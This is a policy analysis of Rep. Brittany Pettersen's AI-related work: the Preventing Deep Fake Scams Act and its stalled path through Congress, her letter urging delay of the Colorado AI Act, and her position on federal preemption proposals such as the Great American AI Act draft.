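The House AI Task Force delivered its 253-page report, which has 66 key findings, on December 17. MeriTalk's *Lieu, Obernolte Roll Out Legislative Package to Shape US AI Policy* gives the number of recommendations as 89, while Colorado Politics' *US House task force releases report on AI regulation* gives 85. The members found that the financial industry had used AI for decades and that smaller firms might fall behind because they could not afford it. They recommended that regulators learn more about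 AI and take a "principles-based" approach, which generally means setting broad aims instead of detailed rules.

Pettersen said the report would be a "blueprint for Congress" and called for "strong guardrails and consumer protections." "Blueprint" was a generous description, since the report proposed no specific legislation and favored small steps. Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chaired the Task Force, called it "only the first step," according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Rep. Hakeem Jeffries's office.

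### What the Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act would do

The bill begins by describing a threat to voice banking, which many banks offer for convenience and security. A criminal can clone a person's voice from videos that person posted on social media, and could then use the clone to get into that person's bank account.

Pettersen often describes a different kind of scam, in which the criminal pretends to be a relative and persuades the victim to send money. A bank can stop the first kind by no longer accepting a voice as proof of identity, but that doesn't help when the real customer approves the payment. Federal rules also generally give customers much less protection for transfers they made themselves. The bill's wording is broad enough to cover both kinds of scam.

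Under the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025), the current version, the Treasury secretary would chair a panel of seven officials. The other six lead:

- the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks
- the Federal Reserve
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits
- the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau
- the National Credit Union Administration
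- the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which works against money laundering

Any of the seven could send someone in their place. The panel would have 90 days from the bill's enactment to ask for public comment. It would also have to consult banks and credit unions of different sizes, companies that sell them AI services, and AI experts. Within a year of enactment, it would have to give Congress a report with five parts:

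- how banks and credit unions protect themselves and consumers from AI-enabled fraud
- standard definitions of terms such as "machine learning" and "deep fakes"
- the risks of criminals using AI to steal data and identities or commit fraud
- best practices for financial institutions to protect their customers
- recommendations for new laws and regulations

The panel would shut down 90 days after issuing its final report. Its best practices for banks and recommendations to Congress would not be binding, and the bill does not require banks to change their security or AI companies to restrict voice cloning.

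### Whether a study is enough

The best argument for a study is that regulators have information Congress lacks. They examine banks, see confidential information about their defenses, and can compare what works across many institutions. A rushed rule could also do harm. A ban on voice banking, for example, would take a useful service from customers who have trouble with screens and passwords, and it would not stop criminals from calling people and pretending to be their grandchildren.

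AARP, which represents older Americans, endorsed the bill, saying it would help banks and regulators understand AI well enough to prevent fraud. Mike Flood, the bill's main co-sponsor and Pettersen's Republican partner on housing bills, called it a "first step." Pettersen argued that policy had to "get ahead of scammers" who were already using AI to impersonate people's loved ones.

Her evidence for the scale of the problem is weaker. *Reps. Pettersen, Flood Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Address Bank Scams*, published by her office, cites Federal Trade Commission (FTC) data showing that consumers reported losing more than $10 billion to fraud in 2023, nearly 15% more than the year before. But this figure covers all kinds of reported fraud and does not show how much of it involved AI. A study could help answer that, but the bill does not ask for an estimate of losses, and it leaves the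 FTC, which collected the data, off the panel.

Published criticism of the bill is hard to find, but one can reasonably argue that it does too little, because Congress had already studied the subject at length. An earlier AI task force in the same committee held ten hearings between 2019 and 2022, the working group later held six roundtables, and the House AI Task Force then consulted more than 100 experts.

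Other members of Congress have proposed bills that, unlike Pettersen's, would put duties on the businesses that carry scams or the people who commit them. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes one proposal to require both identity checks for advertisers and systems for detecting fraudulent ads. Another, the AI Fraud Accountability Act, would prohibit certain digital impersonations of real or imaginary people.

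Consumer advocates want faster action too. Winters (2026), testifying to the Senate Aging Committee in July, said that scam losses had "absolutely exploded" since generative AI came onto the market, and gave Congress a list of policy recommendations. The timing makes waiting look riskier, though it does not prove that AI caused the increase.

I think the study was a better idea in 2023 than it is now. If Congress had passed the bill when Pettersen first introduced it, the regulators would have reported by about the end of 2024. If it passed the same text in early 2027, they would report in early 2028, and any new rules would come later.

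### The bill's path through Congress

Pettersen introduced the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (H.R. 5808) on September 28, 2023, with Flood as the only co-sponsor. The committee created its working group four months later, so the bill did not originate in either panel. The committee put the bill on the agenda for its July 2024 hearing on AI, but the bill lapsed at the end of the 118th Congress.

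She reintroduced the bill on February 27, 2025, as H.R. 1734. The text was nearly identical, but this time she started with five co-sponsors: Flood, Republican Brian Fitzpatrick, and Democrats Suzanne Bonamici, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Josh Harder. Bonamici and Ocasio-Cortez had served with her on the House AI Task Force.

Senators Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, and Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced a companion bill, the *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act* (2025), on June 18 as S. 2117. A companion is a matching bill that lets the other chamber start work without waiting. It went to the Senate Banking Committee.

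On December 10, 2025, the House committee held a hearing on AI in financial services, with H.R. 1734 as one of six measures on the agenda. Four of the five witnesses came from companies: Google Cloud, Nasdaq, Zillow and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The fifth came from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. The House Financial Services Committee's *From Principles to Policy* (2025) summarizes the measures. Two are useful comparisons with Pettersen's bill:

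- **AI PLAN Act**, by Iowa Republican Zach Nunn: makes the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce departments develop a strategy against the use of AI in financial crime.
- **Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act**, by Hill: lets financial firms test AI projects with less regulation and less risk of enforcement action.

The committee approved the AI PLAN Act at a markup on May 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Advances Bills to Mitigate AI-Driven Financial Fraud* (2026). The vote was 52–0, according to Congress Docket's *From Principles to Policy*. FindKnowDo's *HFS Advances Fraud-Prevention Legislation* also lists Hill's bill among those the committee advanced. Pettersen's bill was still in committee in September, according to PolicySoup's *Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act*, and does not appear to have moved since. Like her wildfire bills, it will lapse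 in January unless Congress enacts it first.

It is unclear why the committee did not advance the bill, which has support from both parties and would cost banks almost nothing. Republicans may have seen little need for both it and Nunn's AI PLAN Act, since the two partly overlap. But Nunn's bill would have three departments write a national strategy, while Pettersen's would have bank regulators issue advice that banks could use to protect customers.

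In April 2026, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had chaired the House AI Task Force, introduced the American Leadership in AI Act, a larger bill that did not include Pettersen's either. It combined more than 20 bipartisan proposals, many based on the Task Force's recommendations, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026), published by Lieu's office.

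The table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) lists sections on AI in financial crimes and the impersonation of federal officials, but none on Pettersen's panel of regulators. LegiScan's *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) does not list H.R. 1734 as a related bill or Pettersen as a sponsor. The act went to seven House committees, but not to Financial Services.

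### The letter on the Colorado AI Act

Pettersen was also cautious about AI rules in her own state. The Colorado AI Act, which Governor Polis signed in May 2024, aims mainly to prevent discrimination by AI that helps businesses and governments make important decisions about people in areas such as hiring, education, health care and banking. People must be told that an AI system is involved and have a chance to correct their data and appeal a decision that goes against them. The state attorney general enforces the law, which gives individuals no new right to sue.

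The law was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Legislators, businesses and consumer groups spent months trying to revise it, but on May 5, 2025, a state Senate committee killed the resulting bill at the request of its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez. Hours later, Pettersen signed a letter asking the legislature to delay the law until January 2027. The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* lists the other signers as Polis, Senator Bennet, Representative Neguse, Attorney General Weiser and Denver mayor Mike Johnston.

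The signers wanted time for a framework that "protects privacy and fairness without stifling innovation." The same day, Weiser, whose office would have to enforce the law, said in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) that the 2024 bill had moved too quickly through the legislature. He warned of unintended consequences and a competitive disadvantage for Colorado.

Supporters of the law wanted to keep the February date so that people would soon know when AI was helping to decide whether they got a job or a loan. Senator Hickenlooper refused to sign the letter because, as a former governor, he thought members of Congress could be unhelpful when they got involved in state business, according to KUNC's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions*.

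The letter had little chance of success that spring because the session ended two days later, and May 5 was the last day to introduce a bill that could still pass. In August, after a special session, Polis signed a bill for a shorter delay. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* gives the new date as June 30, 2026, five months later than planned and six months earlier than the signers asked for. In March 2026, the law had still not taken effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

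*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) argued that the August delay only gave the industry another session to weaken the law or get it repealed. The failed talks support part of this argument, since more time had not produced an agreement before. Still, a law that its own enforcer considers flawed could serve consumers badly. A short delay with specific changes already agreed on would have been easier to defend than the letter's 11-month delay, which left the changes to be worked out later.

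### Preemption and advanced AI

The letter asked Colorado to delay its own law. It did not ask Congress for preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law on the same subject. Later that month the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate removed it. Two of the letter's signers disagreed about the ban. Polis supported preemption for several years, while Weiser opposed the ten-year version, so Pettersen's signature is little evidence of her own view on preemption.

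She has come closest to taking a position in an interview about the House AI Task Force report. Colorado Politics reported that she and other Colorado members of Congress thought federal AI legislation would be far more effective than a "patchwork" of state laws. This view favors federal action but not necessarily preemption, because Congress could set minimum protections and let states add to them instead of stopping states from going further. The Task Force found that preemption had advantages and disadvantages, and recommended a study of existing state laws.

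On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more specific proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. It would therefore probably spare Colorado's rules on notices and appeals, though it could displace some duties on developers. The draft would also double the fines for money laundering and several kinds of fraud when criminals use AI (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026)).

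Pettersen does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) names four other members who supported the draft and a dozen bills incorporated into it, but not Pettersen or her bill. The three co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft on the day of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" (House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026)). Jeffries had promised Democrats from the Task Force "key roles" in the commission (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025)), but Pettersen was not a co-chair, and the statement is not evidence of her view.

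The draft would also make the largest AI developers publish plans for handling catastrophic risks and submit to outside audits. Pettersen does not appear to have spoken publicly about risks of this kind, such as advanced AI helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. When she joined the Task Force, she talked about election deepfakes and "bank fraud perpetuated by high-tech scams," according to Ark Valley Voice. After the Task Force's report came out, she also mentioned identity theft and competition with China, saying, "I don't want a future where China's leading on AI."
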